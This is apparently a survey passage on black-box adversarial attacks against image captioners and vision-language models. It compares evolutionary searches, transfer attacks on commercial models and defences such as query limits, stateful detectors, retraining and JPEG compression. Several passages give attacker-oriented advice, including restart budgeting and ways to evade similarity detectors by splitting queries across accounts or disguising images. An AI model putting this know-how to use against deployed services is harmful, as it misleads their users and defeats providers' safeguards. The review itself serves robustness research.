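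A median query count that covers only successful attacks is more misleading when most attacks fail. ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, succeeded on 18 of 100 ImageNet images, and its median of 2.6 million queries covers only those 18. The median over all 100 images is undefined because most of the attacks never succeeded.

AAA's average of 46 generations may make the attack look faster than it is. Under Zeng and colleagues' definition, a search that levels off at a wrong caption has still found its best solution, so quick failures lower the average.

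### Reporting repeated runs

Researchers should choose the stopping rule and the query limit before the experiment, then attack many photographs from several random starts each. Ten starts on one photograph show how much the result depends on the random start, but not whether the attack works on other photographs. If researchers attack 100 photographs once each, they can't tell whether a failure came from a hard photograph or an unlucky start. Five starts on each of the 100 photographs let them distinguish the two.

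The main plot should show the median of the best fitness so far against the number of queries, with a band for the middle half of the runs. The query count should include the starting population and any earlier search such as Ask. The median is more informative than the mean, which a few very long or very bad runs can distort. For each run, researchers can also record the number of queries at the first success, at the last improvement and when D falls below a chosen level. The same record should include the size of the perturbation.

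Papers also need to give the actual number of individuals, because "popsize" in SciPy is a multiplier. For a problem with 2,500 variables, the default of 15 means 37,500 individuals.

The most useful figure for an attacker is the share of runs that have succeeded by each query count. It includes the failures automatically and also helps in deciding when to give up and restart:

queries per success = average queries per run / share of runs that succeed

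The table applies this to invented success rates, assuming that successful runs end, on average, halfway between one limit and the next.

| Query limit per run | Share of runs that succeed | Average queries per run | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 850 | 2,833 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1,450 | 2,900 |
| 4,000 | 55% | 2,400 | 4,364 |

Here a limit of 1,000 queries uses about as many queries per success as a limit of 2,000, while a limit of 4,000 uses about 50% more. The attacker can stop well before the search converges and start again with new random noise. This works only if a restart has the same chance of success as the original run. If most failures come from photographs on which every start fails, restarting wastes queries, so success rates should be reported for each photograph as well as for the whole set.

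## Comparisons between search methods

Published comparisons of search methods on captioning models report the number of generations or the quality of the final captions, but not queries per success, which would be a fair basis for comparison. Some also give each method a different perturbation limit.

### A genetic algorithm that converged too soon

Zeng and colleagues tried three versions of AAA's main search. Two use differential evolution, one with current-to-best mutation and one with random mutation. The third is a stud genetic algorithm, in which the best individual (the stud) is a parent of every child. The current-to-best results match those for ViT-GPT2 at a mean change of 25, so the whole comparison probably uses that setting.

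| Search | Generations to best fitness | METEOR | BLEU | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE, current-to-best | 46 | 0.696 | 0.658 | 0.950 |
| DE, random mutation | 57 | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.871 |
| Stud genetic algorithm | 15 | 0.327 | 0.279 | 0.748 |

Convergence speed was a poor basis for choosing a search method. The genetic algorithm converged fastest, three times as fast as the best method, but gave by far the worst captions. Its CLIP similarity was only 30% of the way from the average clean image's score to that of an exact match, compared with 64% for random mutation and 86% for current-to-best.

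Zeng and colleagues say that the genetic algorithm easily gets stuck in local optima, and the role of the stud makes this plausible. If every child takes half its values from the stud and replaces its other parent, the number of values in which an average individual differs from the stud halves every generation, as long as the stud stays the same. After 15 generations, only about 6 of the 196,608 values would differ, apart from new mutations. Current-to-best DE also pulls the population towards its best member, but it adds random differences that nearly cancel the loss of variety.

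If all three searches used 40 individuals, the genetic algorithm reached its best fitness after about 660 queries and current-to-best DE after about 1,900. An attacker could therefore run the genetic algorithm almost three times with the same number of queries. If its METEOR scores are normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 0.254, the best of three runs would average about 0.54, which would match random mutation but still be well below 0.696. This estimate is optimistic because some of the variation probably comes from hard targets that a restart wouldn't make easier, and because the attacker would also use queries checking whether each run had stopped improving.

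The gap between the two versions of DE is less certain. If the averages come from ten runs each, the METEOR difference of 0.158 is 1.5 times its standard error, and the difference of 11 generations is 0.6 times its standard error. The genetic algorithm trails current-to-best DE by about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

Zeng and colleagues don't give the mutation rate or other settings of the genetic algorithm, so their result is evidence against only the version they tested. A higher mutation rate or less strict selection of parents might have kept the algorithm searching for longer.

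### Differential evolution, particle swarms and gradients

Li and colleagues compared DE in AICAttack with three other methods on COCO images. In particle swarm optimisation (PSO), each individual, or particle, has a velocity that carries it from one position to the next:

new velocity = w × old velocity + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(swarm's best − x)

Here x is the particle's current position, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and w, c₁ and c₂ are settings. The search keeps every particle instead of selecting survivors, and it stores the best perturbation each particle has found.

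The other two methods use gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times, bringing the image back within the limit after each one. The table shows how much each method lowered BLEU-2.

| Search | Iterations | Limit | Fall, Show, Attend and Tell | Fall, BLIP |
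|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 5 | 50 | 0.188 | 0.104 |
| PSO | 50 | 16 | 0.135 | 0.077 |
| PGD | 30 | 8 | 0.122 | 0.042 |
| FGSM | 30 | 8 | 0.103 | 0.056 |

DE also came first on the other four scores Li and colleagues report for each model, but it could change a pixel value by up to three times as much as PSO could. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that AICAttack does more damage as this limit rises, so some of DE's lead probably comes from its higher limit.

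PSO also had an L2 limit of 5.0, which probably applies to pixel values between 0 and 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, changing a single pixel value by 5 would reach the limit, and PSO could hardly have done the damage shown in the table. If the limit does apply to the 0 to 1 scale, the maximum change of 16 was stricter, as long as PSO altered the same number of pixels as DE.

The gradient attacks could change the whole attention region, which is half the image, while DE changed 500 or 1,000 pixels. Li and colleagues don't make clear whether the limit of 8 applies to each of the 30 steps or to the total change.

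The iteration counts don't show that DE needs less computation. Fifty particles over 50 iterations use 2,550 queries, including those for the starting swarm. AICAttack's five generations use fewer only if its unreported population size is below 425. A gradient method processes one image per iteration, so 30 iterations take far less computation than several hundred queries, even with the extra work of calculating gradients.

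A more basic problem is that the gradient attacks are supposed to maximise the fall in BLEU, whose gradient is zero wherever the caption stays the same. An attack that follows the printed formula would therefore almost never change the image. Li and colleagues must have used another objective, such as the probability of the correct caption's words, but they don't say which, and a poor substitute would make any gradient method look weak.

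PGD is essentially a repeated form of FGSM and is normally the stronger attack, yet on BLIP it lowered BLEU-2 by less than FGSM did, which suggests that the gradient attacks weren't working properly. PGD can do well against captioners when it has a suitable loss. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it replaced the intended object in 62.5% of Florence-2's captions. The AICAttack comparison therefore doesn't show that DE is better than gradient attacks.

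### Three optimisers inside CoEvoAttack

Lin and colleagues ran CoEvoAttack with DE, PSO and a real-coded genetic algorithm, which works directly on decimal numbers. Every perturbation also takes gradient steps, so their experiment compares ways of managing a population of gradient attacks. The first row of the table, taken from their ablation, gives the result for a single perturbation with the same evolved text embeddings.

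| Search over perturbations | Success on captions | Success on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbation, gradient steps only | 60.9% | 44.0% |
| PSO | 57.1% | 41.1% |
| DE | 79.4% | 39.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 70.7% | 44.3% |

Differential evolution performed best on captions, but Lin and colleagues chose the genetic algorithm because it performed best overall across the four tasks. With 3,000 images, the differences on captions are far too large to be due to chance.

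Across all four tasks, no population-based method clearly beat a single perturbation, and PSO did worse than one on both measures. DE and the genetic algorithm beat it on captions, but if their populations had the usual nine members, they used about nine times as many gradient calculations. A fairer comparison would use nine single perturbations with different starting noise and keep the best.

DE's results are also suspiciously close to those of the standard attack when it can change the whole image (79.0% on captions and 38.5% on all four tasks). Lin and colleagues say they changed only the optimiser in this comparison. But if the DE version ignored the object's boundary by mistake, its lead on captions came from having more pixels to change.

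### Seven optimisers on image classifiers

The broadest comparison uses classifiers. Zarzecki and Arabas tested a genetic algorithm, plain DE and three versions of DE that adjust their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE). They also tested grey wolf optimisation, in which individuals follow the three best members of the population, and INFO, which builds new individuals from weighted averages. The attacker sees class probabilities and succeeds with any wrong class. The fitness, where higher is better, is

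fitness = −log(probability of the correct class) − α × size of the perturbation

The weight α sets how strongly the fitness penalises large changes. The printed formula squares the perturbation's L2 norm, but the published fitness values match the unsquared norm. For example, with α = 100 and the smallest limit, the genetic algorithm's perturbations have a norm of about 0.29. The penalty would be about 29 with the unsquared norm and about 8 with the squared norm. The reported fitness is −28.85.

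The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 0.2, or 51 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57% | 97% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Plain DE | 60% | 74% | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| JADE | 55% | 82% | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| SADE | 56% | 66% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| SHADE | 56% | 90% | 77% | 73% | 71% |
| Grey wolf | 10% | 62% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
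| INFO | 53% | 53% | 55% | 55% | 52% |

With α = 0.1, the genetic algorithm clearly beats plain DE, the reverse of AAA's ranking. The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/77, so the test set probably had 77 images, with the genetic algorithm succeeding on 75 and plain DE on 57.

The best-performing method changes with α, even though the classifier, images and population size stay the same. Plain DE performs best with no penalty, the genetic algorithm at α = 0.1 and 1, and grey wolf at 10 and 100. At α = 100, the penalty on the genetic algorithm's perturbations is over 500, while the probability term usually contributes only a few points, so the fitness mainly rewards smaller perturbations. A method that is good at shrinking them may fool the classifier less often, and the success rate at that setting is therefore a poor measure of how well a method optimises.

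### What the first successes mean

In the column without a penalty, the average time to first success is 1.0 for every method. This almost certainly means one iteration of 500 individuals rather than one query, since the first image is unlikely to have fooled the classifier in every successful run.

Random starting noise alone probably does not explain the attacks' success. If it did, all seven methods should have had similar success rates, because they start from the same kind of noise, but grey wolf succeeded on only 10% of images. The sizes of the successful perturbations also differ. Random noise within this limit has a root-mean-square change of 0.2/√3, or about 0.115. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations are close to this, at 0.111, but plain DE's are larger (0.138) and grey wolf's are smaller (0.066). The figure of 1.0 therefore probably includes one round of breeding.

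The other 499 iterations added no successes, which is odd for a search designed only to lower the probability of the correct class. Without a penalty, the genetic algorithm's average fitness was 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. With α = 0.1, the same term averages about 3.25 once the penalty is added back, or a probability of about 4%. The search therefore lowered the probability further when large perturbations were penalized. The runs without a penalty may have stopped early, or the software may have saved only their first iteration. Either way, this column is weak evidence of how the methods compare over a long search.

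The results with α = 0.1 are more informative. The genetic algorithm's first success came after 4.2 iterations on average, or roughly 2,100 queries, and it succeeded on 31 more images than in the runs without a penalty. Later generations seem to have helped. However, another few thousand random perturbations might also have succeeded on some of those 31 images, and Zarzecki and Arabas did not test this.

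### Many local optima, or many solutions

Zarzecki and Arabas argue that these attacks need global search methods because the problem has many local optima, meaning perturbations that no small change can improve. To test this, they used a simple local search that raises one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps the change if the fitness doesn't fall. Once the classifier makes a mistake, the search goes through the altered values and reduces each as far as it can without undoing the mistake. They report that runs with 1,000 random seeds per image ended with different perturbations and fitness values.

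This shows that many different perturbations fool the classifier, but it is weaker evidence for local optima. Suppose an image has two colour values, and the classifier makes a mistake whenever the changes to them add up to at least 10. One run might end with changes of 4 and 6, and another with 9 and 1. In both runs, reducing either change alone would stop the classifier from making the mistake. The smallest successful perturbation, measured by L2 distance, is 5 and 5, and a search could move steadily towards it from either result by lowering one value while raising the other. The runs end in different places because the local search changes only one value at a time.

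The number of successful perturbations may matter more to an attacker than the number of local optima. If many perturbations succeed, several short searches may do better than one long search for the best perturbation.

### Searching for small perturbations

A single fitness score has to combine damage and visibility with a weight such as α, whereas a multi-objective search scores them separately. It ranks one perturbation above another only if the first is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, so the population can hold several compromises at once.

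*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) compares five versions of differential evolution (DE) for attacking image classifiers. The single-objective version optimizes only for misclassification. The other four also minimize the number of changed pixels and differ in how they select survivors. Each version used a population of 20 for up to 600 generations and ran ten times on every combination of 150 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers.

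The single-objective version succeeded most often. A version that selects survivors with NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels. Another version, based on MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many weighted single-objective problems, came close to the best success rate but changed the most pixels.

In one example, cleaning up the result afterwards mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On a photograph of a spaniel, the single-objective attack changed 28 pixels, the NSGA-II version 16 and the MOEA/D version 6,098. Bartlett and colleagues then moved altered pixels back towards their original colours for as long as the classifier still misclassified the image, which left 3, 2 and 3 changed pixels respectively. The clean-up took 7,739 repetitions for MOEA/D but only 47 for NSGA-II, so starting with a small perturbation saved many queries.

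The same clean-up would work on a captioner with decision-based access, because the attacker only has to check whether the output is still the target caption. AAA has no such step, and adding one might shrink its perturbations considerably.

### Searches with one candidate

A search can keep a single image instead of a population, make a random change and accept it if the score improves, much as the local search of Zarzecki and Arabas does. One version, the (1+1) evolution strategy, also adjusts the size of its changes, making them larger if more than about a fifth succeed and smaller otherwise.

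*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that random search with a single candidate can be highly effective against classifiers when the attacker sees class probabilities. Each step picks a random square in the image and pushes its pixel values to the edge of the allowed range. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack succeeded more often than the previous best attack and needed between about a third and just over half as many queries on average. The previous best attack estimates the signs of the gradient and doesn't use a population, so the result shows that one candidate can be enough but doesn't show that it works better than many. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks against defended classifiers, cautions that the random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

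Williams and Li tested their Art-Attack, which evolves a single arrangement of transparent shapes, against GenAttack, the population-based genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. Both had the same limit on changes to the image and up to 10,000 queries per attack. With 100 circles, Art-Attack reached the target class in 94% to 99% of cases on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, after an average of about 890 to 1,090 queries. It used up to 50% fewer queries than the other attacks tested.

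GenAttack seems to have performed well below its usual level in this test. Williams and Li write that even the worst settings of Art-Attack beat it, and with five circles Art-Attack succeeded in only 54% to 59% of cases. In the paper that introduced it, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images with a median of 804 queries. The classifiers were different, but Williams and Li also made GenAttack evolve a coarse 8-by-8 noise image, which may have kept it from finding good perturbations. Because the two attacks represent an image so differently, the result can't be attributed to the number of candidates.

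CMA-ES, which learns which variables to change together, is another strong competitor when there are few variables. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) reports that CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy were its two best methods on classifiers. It also describes CMA-ES as "catastrophically slow" with many variables because of its matrix calculations. To use it on a captioner, an attacker would have to evolve something with far fewer variables than the full image, such as coarse noise or a few shapes.

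### Estimating gradients from queries

An attacker can also query the model with many randomly changed copies of one image and estimate a gradient from the outputs. In tests on classifiers, Williams and Li found that Art-Attack also beat an attack of this kind.

AutoZOOM, another gradient-estimating attack, fooled the classifiers on every image, but after 10,000 queries its average maximum change was still 0.41 to 0.43, above the perturbation limit of 0.05. It would have ranked first on success rate alone, even though none of its images met the limit.

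Captioning models provide a little evidence. Zeng and colleagues tested a rival method that alters the image using an encoder's gradients, then improves it using gradients estimated from queries. On ViT-GPT2 at a mean change of 25, the query stage raised METEOR from 0.414 to 0.433. In the black-box version, which uses an outside encoder, it raised the score from 0.206 to 0.221. Both gains are much smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 0.11 to 0.23.

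A likely reason is caption plateaus, where the estimated gradient is zero. Larger shifts would change the caption more often but estimate the gradient near the image less accurately. In one timing test, adding the query stage made the attack take 68 seconds longer. AAA's main search takes only 53 seconds on average, so too little computing time is probably not the explanation. However, Zeng and colleagues don't report the number of queries, so this comparison doesn't control for it.

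### Why the rankings disagree

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* warned in 2021 that different evolutionary algorithms can perform very differently on the same problem. AAA and the study by Zarzecki and Arabas rank DE and genetic algorithms in opposite orders, but on different problems, so their results don't contradict each other.

The type of fitness is probably the most important difference. A genetic algorithm can identify the better parents from the start if its fitness is based on class probabilities, but fitness scores based on captions often tie. When they do, a stud genetic algorithm may copy an arbitrary image across the whole population before any caption has improved.

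Population size and query budget also complicate the comparison. Zarzecki and Arabas used 500 individuals and AAA used 40, and a larger population takes longer to become uniform. The ranking could change during a run, since a genetic algorithm that converges after 15 generations might be ahead of DE at that point and lose only because DE keeps improving. Zeng and colleagues compare only the final results, so an attacker with a budget of 600 queries can't tell from their table which method to use.

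Tuning could affect the results just as much. Zarzecki and Arabas ran every method with the default settings of a software library. With α = 0.1, SHADE fooled 90% of the images and plain DE 74%, so much of the gap may come from an unsuitable scale factor or crossover rate in plain DE. Lin and colleagues built CoEvoAttack around a genetic algorithm, which may have given that algorithm an advantage over DE and PSO.

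The number of variables also differs. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, the genetic algorithm's advantage over plain DE mostly disappeared. With α = 0.1 and a maximum change of 0.2, both methods fooled the classifier on every image. With a maximum change of 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 90% of the images and DE on 80%, a difference of only two images if, as the percentages suggest, there were 20. ImageNet images are closer in size to AAA's than CIFAR-10 images are, but almost any method could fool the classifier at the higher limit, so the test couldn't distinguish good methods from adequate ones.

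### Whether a population beats one candidate

No study has shown that searching with a population beats searching with a single candidate on a captioning model when both use the same number of queries. On classifiers, single-candidate searches have matched or beaten more complicated methods, though mostly with class probabilities to guide them. CoEvoAttack's populations improved its results on captions but used more computation. They hardly helped on all four tasks together.

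A population search is clearly faster than a single search, which has to wait for each caption before making the next change. Based on the times Zeng and colleagues measured, 4,000 queries would take a single search about 13 minutes and a population of 40 less than two minutes.

An attacker could run 40 single searches in parallel, for 100 steps each, and finish as quickly as a population of 40 using the same 4,000 queries. The only difference would be that members of a population share what they find, by breeding or by moving towards the best image. Comparing the two methods with the same encoding, fitness, tie rule and perturbation limit would show whether sharing helps. It might not help if captions mostly tie, because there would be little useful information to share until one of the searches found a better caption.

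## Tests of transfer, defences and deployed services

Every search compared so far sends the victim model hundreds or thousands of images. An attacker could avoid most of those queries by searching against another captioner that they can run themselves and sending the victim only the finished image. This works only if the image transfers, meaning that it also misleads a model that wasn't used to produce it.

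### From one captioner to another

To test how well AICAttack's images transfer, Li and colleagues altered COCO and Flickr8k images to mislead Show, Attend and Tell, then gave them to three newer captioners: mPLUG, ExpansionNet v2 and BLIP-2. They did the same with images from rival attacks and report that AICAttack's transferred best. They show the falls in BLEU-2 only in charts, without values, so the test is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the falls.

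Like the main experiment, the test lacks a comparison with random colours, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from the search.

Some transfer is plausible because captioners often learn from the same photographs. CoEvoAttack's images changed many captions from two models whose gradients it never used. But an evolutionary search with decision-based access tends to keep images that only just mislead its own captioner. Suppose an alteration lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.44 and raises "dog" to 0.45. The caption is now wrong, and raising "dog" to 0.90 would not improve the fitness. A second captioner with slightly different probabilities may still produce "cat".

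Differences between image encoders make transfer harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that transfer between vision transformers was hardest when the models used different patch sizes. Even within one encoder, moving the picture slightly changes which pixels share a patch. Two crops that shared 60% of their area gave gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1 in the shared region, which means the best changes to those pixels were nearly unrelated between the crops.

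An attacker could try to find more general perturbations by scoring each individual on several open captioners and averaging the results. Using three captioners would triple the computation but still require no queries to the victim model. Neither AICAttack nor AAA does this.

### Commercial models

No one seems to have published a test of an evolutionary attack on a commercial captioner or vision-language model in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is still the 2019 scratch attack by Jere and colleagues on Microsoft's captioning service.

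Results for transfer attacks are much more recent. Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2 takes a photograph and a target picture, and uses gradients from four open CLIP image encoders to alter the photograph until the encoders represent it much like the target. At each step it averages the gradients from several crops, which favours changes that work wherever the patch boundaries fall. The attacker then submits the altered photograph to the commercial model.

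The table shows results for 100 pairs of images, with a maximum change of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. AttackVLM is an older transfer method that uses a single encoder.

| Model | AttackVLM, best encoder | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 97% | 48% |
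| Grok 4.7 | 5% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 95% | 35% |

In the first two columns, an attack counts as successful if GPT-6.1 Sol rates the similarity between the victim's description and the target at only 0.3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is stricter because the description has to match all the keywords that people chose for the target picture. By that measure, the attack succeeds on at most a fifth of images with the three GPT-6 models and on about half with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

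The percentages are also uncertain. In another comparison with the same limit, success on GPT-6 Luna was 58%. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave 53% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% for GPT-6 Luna. The attack clearly works on these models, but its success rates are probably a little lower than those measured in the smaller test.

The perturbations are smaller than AAA's, with a mean change of about 10 compared with 15 or 25 in AAA's main experiments. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out the altered images from a mixed set, participants recognised 42% of them. Halving the maximum change to 8 lowered this to 27%, and the attack still succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the GPT-6 models. At a maximum of 4, it succeeded on at most 20%.

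In AAA's comparison, grey-box attacks became nearly useless when they used CLIP's encoder instead of the victim's. Zeng and colleagues concluded that such attacks depend on having the victim's own encoder. AttackVLM's results fit that conclusion, but M-Attack-V2's show that several well-chosen encoders can make up for not having the victim's.

Transfer attacks now seem a more likely threat to commercial vision-language models than evolutionary search. They do not need a long series of queries, and a faster version of M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per image on one graphics card. Commercial services also often choose words at random, as they did in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so an evolutionary search would have to repeat its queries.

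Evolutionary search is still useful when an attacker wants a particular sentence, because it can score captions against that sentence. M-Attack-V2 instead optimises towards a target picture, so the attacker doesn't control the wording. Evolutionary search is also useful against specialised captioners, which may have encoders quite unlike any open one. The two methods could be combined by using a transfer attack to make a few images for the starting population. If one of these images already produced a caption near the target, the search would begin beyond the first plateau and might need far fewer queries.

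### Limiting the number of queries

Zeng and colleagues write that AAA's high number of queries is a weakness, and that a provider could defend against the attack simply by limiting access. AAA's main search takes about 1,900 queries on average. With a limit of 200 queries, a population of 40 could run for only four generations after the starting one, less than a tenth of the usual number.

A limit per day is weaker than a limit per photograph. At 200 images a day, the average search would take ten days with one account, or one day with ten accounts. A strict daily limit would also affect ordinary customers, such as someone who wants captions for 5,000 holiday photographs. Those photographs differ from one another, whereas the attacker's images are all versions of the same one.

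### Detecting near-identical images

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed using this difference to catch attacks on image classifiers. The defence is stateful, meaning it keeps a record of earlier queries, whereas most defences examine each image separately.

The detector passes every submitted image through an encoder and stores the embedding under the user's account. For each new image, it calculates the average distance from the new embedding to the k nearest ones already stored. If this average falls below a threshold, the detector treats the query as part of an attack, and the provider can reject it or close the account.

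*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that this detector can't begin checking until it has stored k queries, so it raises at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries. With k = 50, a search of 2,040 queries would cause at most 40 alarms. An attacker could avoid all alarms by splitting the search across 41 accounts and sending at most 50 images from each.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises the earlier detector for this weakness against attackers with several accounts. It also notes that the detector had only worked on small datasets, because the similarity encoder is difficult to train. Blacklight instead computes a set of short codes, or fingerprints, from each image and checks whether they match those of earlier queries. All accounts share one table of fingerprints, which the provider clears about once a day. To avoid having any image compared with an earlier one, an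 attacker could submit only one a day, so 1,900 queries would take more than five years.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that, in early tests on classifiers, defences like Blacklight cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%. But those attacks did nothing to hide their queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner anticipated that attackers would try to evade detectors that flag similar queries. In a method they call query blinding, the attacker disguises each image before submitting it, so that the images look less alike to the detector but the answers remain useful. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attacks that choose the direction and size of their steps so that no two queries are similar enough to cross the detection threshold. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models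 Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that known decision-based attacks can get past the Blacklight detector.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers and other non-captioning systems. The two main attacks on captioners would probably produce quite different results in a detector. AICAttack leaves more than 99% of the pixels in BLIP's input images unchanged. If each fingerprint covered 20 neighbouring pixels, roughly three quarters of the fingerprints would match between two altered versions of an image. AAA changes nearly every pixel, so exact matches might be rare at first, although an encoder that compares general appearance could still recognise the photograph.

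Differential evolution also makes hiding harder, because its images become more alike, and so easier to detect, as the population converges on a good solution. An attacker could take larger steps to keep the images different, but would lose the fine adjustments near the end of a search. Rotating or cropping each image would disguise it better, but might change the caption for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

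The provider's main difficulty is false alarms. Stills from a fixed security camera can look like an attack because they are nearly identical. The same could happen to a blind user who takes several pictures of a room to get a good description. A more sensitive alarm would catch more attackers but block more of these users.

Another kind of detector flags images for which a classifier gives its two most likely classes almost equal probabilities, since a search often works close to the boundary between two classes. This method is harder to apply to captions because a captioner may give "sofa" and "couch" similar probabilities on an ordinary photograph, and every word in the caption is another chance for a near tie.

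None of these detectors would stop M-Attack-V2, which can submit a single image.

### Retraining on altered images

A provider can also try to make the captioner more robust by adding altered images, with their correct captions, to its training data. Li and colleagues retrained Show, Attend and Tell with images from AICAttack, then ran the attack again on each retrained version. Running a new attack is a better test than reusing the old images because the search can find new weaknesses.

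They conclude that retraining made the attack less effective. With the full COCO training set, adding 5,000 altered images reduced the reported fall in BLEU-1 by only 4%, from 59.1 points to 56.7. With 5% of the training data, adding 100 altered images cut the fall from 21.6 points to 4.3.

The table's figure of 59.1 is probably the BLEU-1 score that remained after the attack. It can't be right as a fall, because the same attack lowered the same model's BLEU-1 on COCO by only 12.7 points in the main experiment. The model started at 71.824, and subtracting the unrounded figure of 59.124 leaves exactly 12.7. For BLEU-2, 50.381 − 31.581 is exactly 18.8, which also matches the fall in the main experiment. The same calculation for BLEU-4 gives 13.5, close to the main experiment's 13.1.

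If that explanation is correct, the conclusion reverses:

| Altered images added to the full data | BLEU-1 figure in the paper | Fall if that is the remaining score | BLEU-2 figure in the paper | Fall if that is the remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 12.7 | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 58.3 | 13.5 | 30.3 | 20.0 |
| 2,000 | 58.0 | 13.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| 3,000 | 57.3 | 14.5 | 29.7 | 20.7 |
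| 5,000 | 56.7 | 15.2 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

Each batch of altered images would then have made the model slightly more vulnerable. The exact matches are strong evidence that the full-data results are remaining scores, but this reading doesn't work for the small-data model with 100 added images. Its figures are 4.3 for BLEU-1 and 5.0 for BLEU-2, and a set of captions practically never scores higher on word pairs than on single words. Both numbers are plausible as falls in score, so the table may mix remaining scores with falls.

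The small-data result is surprising, even if it does show a fall. The original COCO training set has about 83,000 images, so 100 altered images are about 2% of the small set, while 5,000 are about 6% of the full set. The smaller proportion apparently helped far more. It also raised BLEU-1 on clean images by 3.3 points, a large gain from so few examples. Li and colleagues don't measure chance variation between training runs, which may explain some of the difference.

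The benefit may also have been limited because they kept a ready-made image encoder and trained only the decoder. The encoder, which processes the altered pixels first, therefore never learned from them. Retraining didn't harm ordinary captions, as BLEU-1 on clean images changed by less than 0.1 with the full data. Adding 5,000 altered images increased the time for each pass through the training data from 1.42 to 2.04 hours, not counting the time needed to make the images.

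Results from classifiers suggest that training on altered images can slow an evolutionary attack without stopping it. Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack on a version of Inception-v3 whose training data included altered images made with other models. The attack still succeeded on 95 of 100 photographs, but it needed a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as for the ordinary version.

### Compression, resizing and random noise

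Retraining is expensive, so a provider may prefer to process each image before the captioner receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If a service halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, and AICAttack has changed one pixel in a block by 50, the averaged pixel changes by only 12.5.

Processing like this also creates more ties. For example, if the service rounds every colour value down to a multiple of 8, 97 and 102 both become 96, so two individuals whose values all differ by less than 8 may reach the captioner as the same image. Differential evolution takes smaller steps as its population converges, so many steps late in a run would have no effect.

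A search that queries a service can select perturbations that survive the service's image processing, because every caption it receives reflects that processing. Alzantot and colleagues showed this for classifiers in 2018. Against a defence that removed three bits from each colour value, their evolutionary attack, GenAttack, succeeded on 93% of CIFAR-10 images and 95% of ImageNet images. The median number of queries more than tripled on CIFAR-10, to 2,796, and rose by about half on ImageNet, to 16,301.

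The attack succeeded 88% and 89% of the time against JPEG compression, but this test allowed changes three times as large, up to 38 on the 0 to 255 scale. The defence may therefore have helped by forcing larger changes, which are easier to notice.

JPEG compression did little against M-Attack-V2 in tests on older commercial models, even though transfer images can't be tuned to the service's processing. With compression, the attack's success rate went from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o, from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7 and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. A stronger defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise. Its stronger setting reduced the success rate to between 6% and 8% on all three models. Zhao and colleagues compare that setting to generating the image anew, so it may also remove details that an honest user wants described, but they don't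 test this.

Random processing causes a different problem for an evolutionary search because the same image can get a different score each time. Suppose a trial image has a true distance of 0.29 from the wanted caption and its parent has 0.36, but randomness adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The search will then pick the parent 31% of the time, even though the trial is better. Averaging 32 queries per image reduces this to about 0.3%, but would increase AAA's 1,900 queries to roughly 61,000.

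If an attacker doesn't average scores over repeated queries, a lucky score can distort the search. In standard differential evolution, a parent keeps its old score until a child matches or beats it. A poor image that once received an unusually good caption can therefore survive for many generations and, under current-to-best mutation, pull the whole population towards it.

Alzantot and colleagues used 32 queries per candidate image against a defence that randomly drops half the pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. GenAttack still succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again with the larger changes, but the median attack took 5,888 × 32 queries, or about 188,000. The defence also cut the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40% unless the classifier was retrained on processed images.
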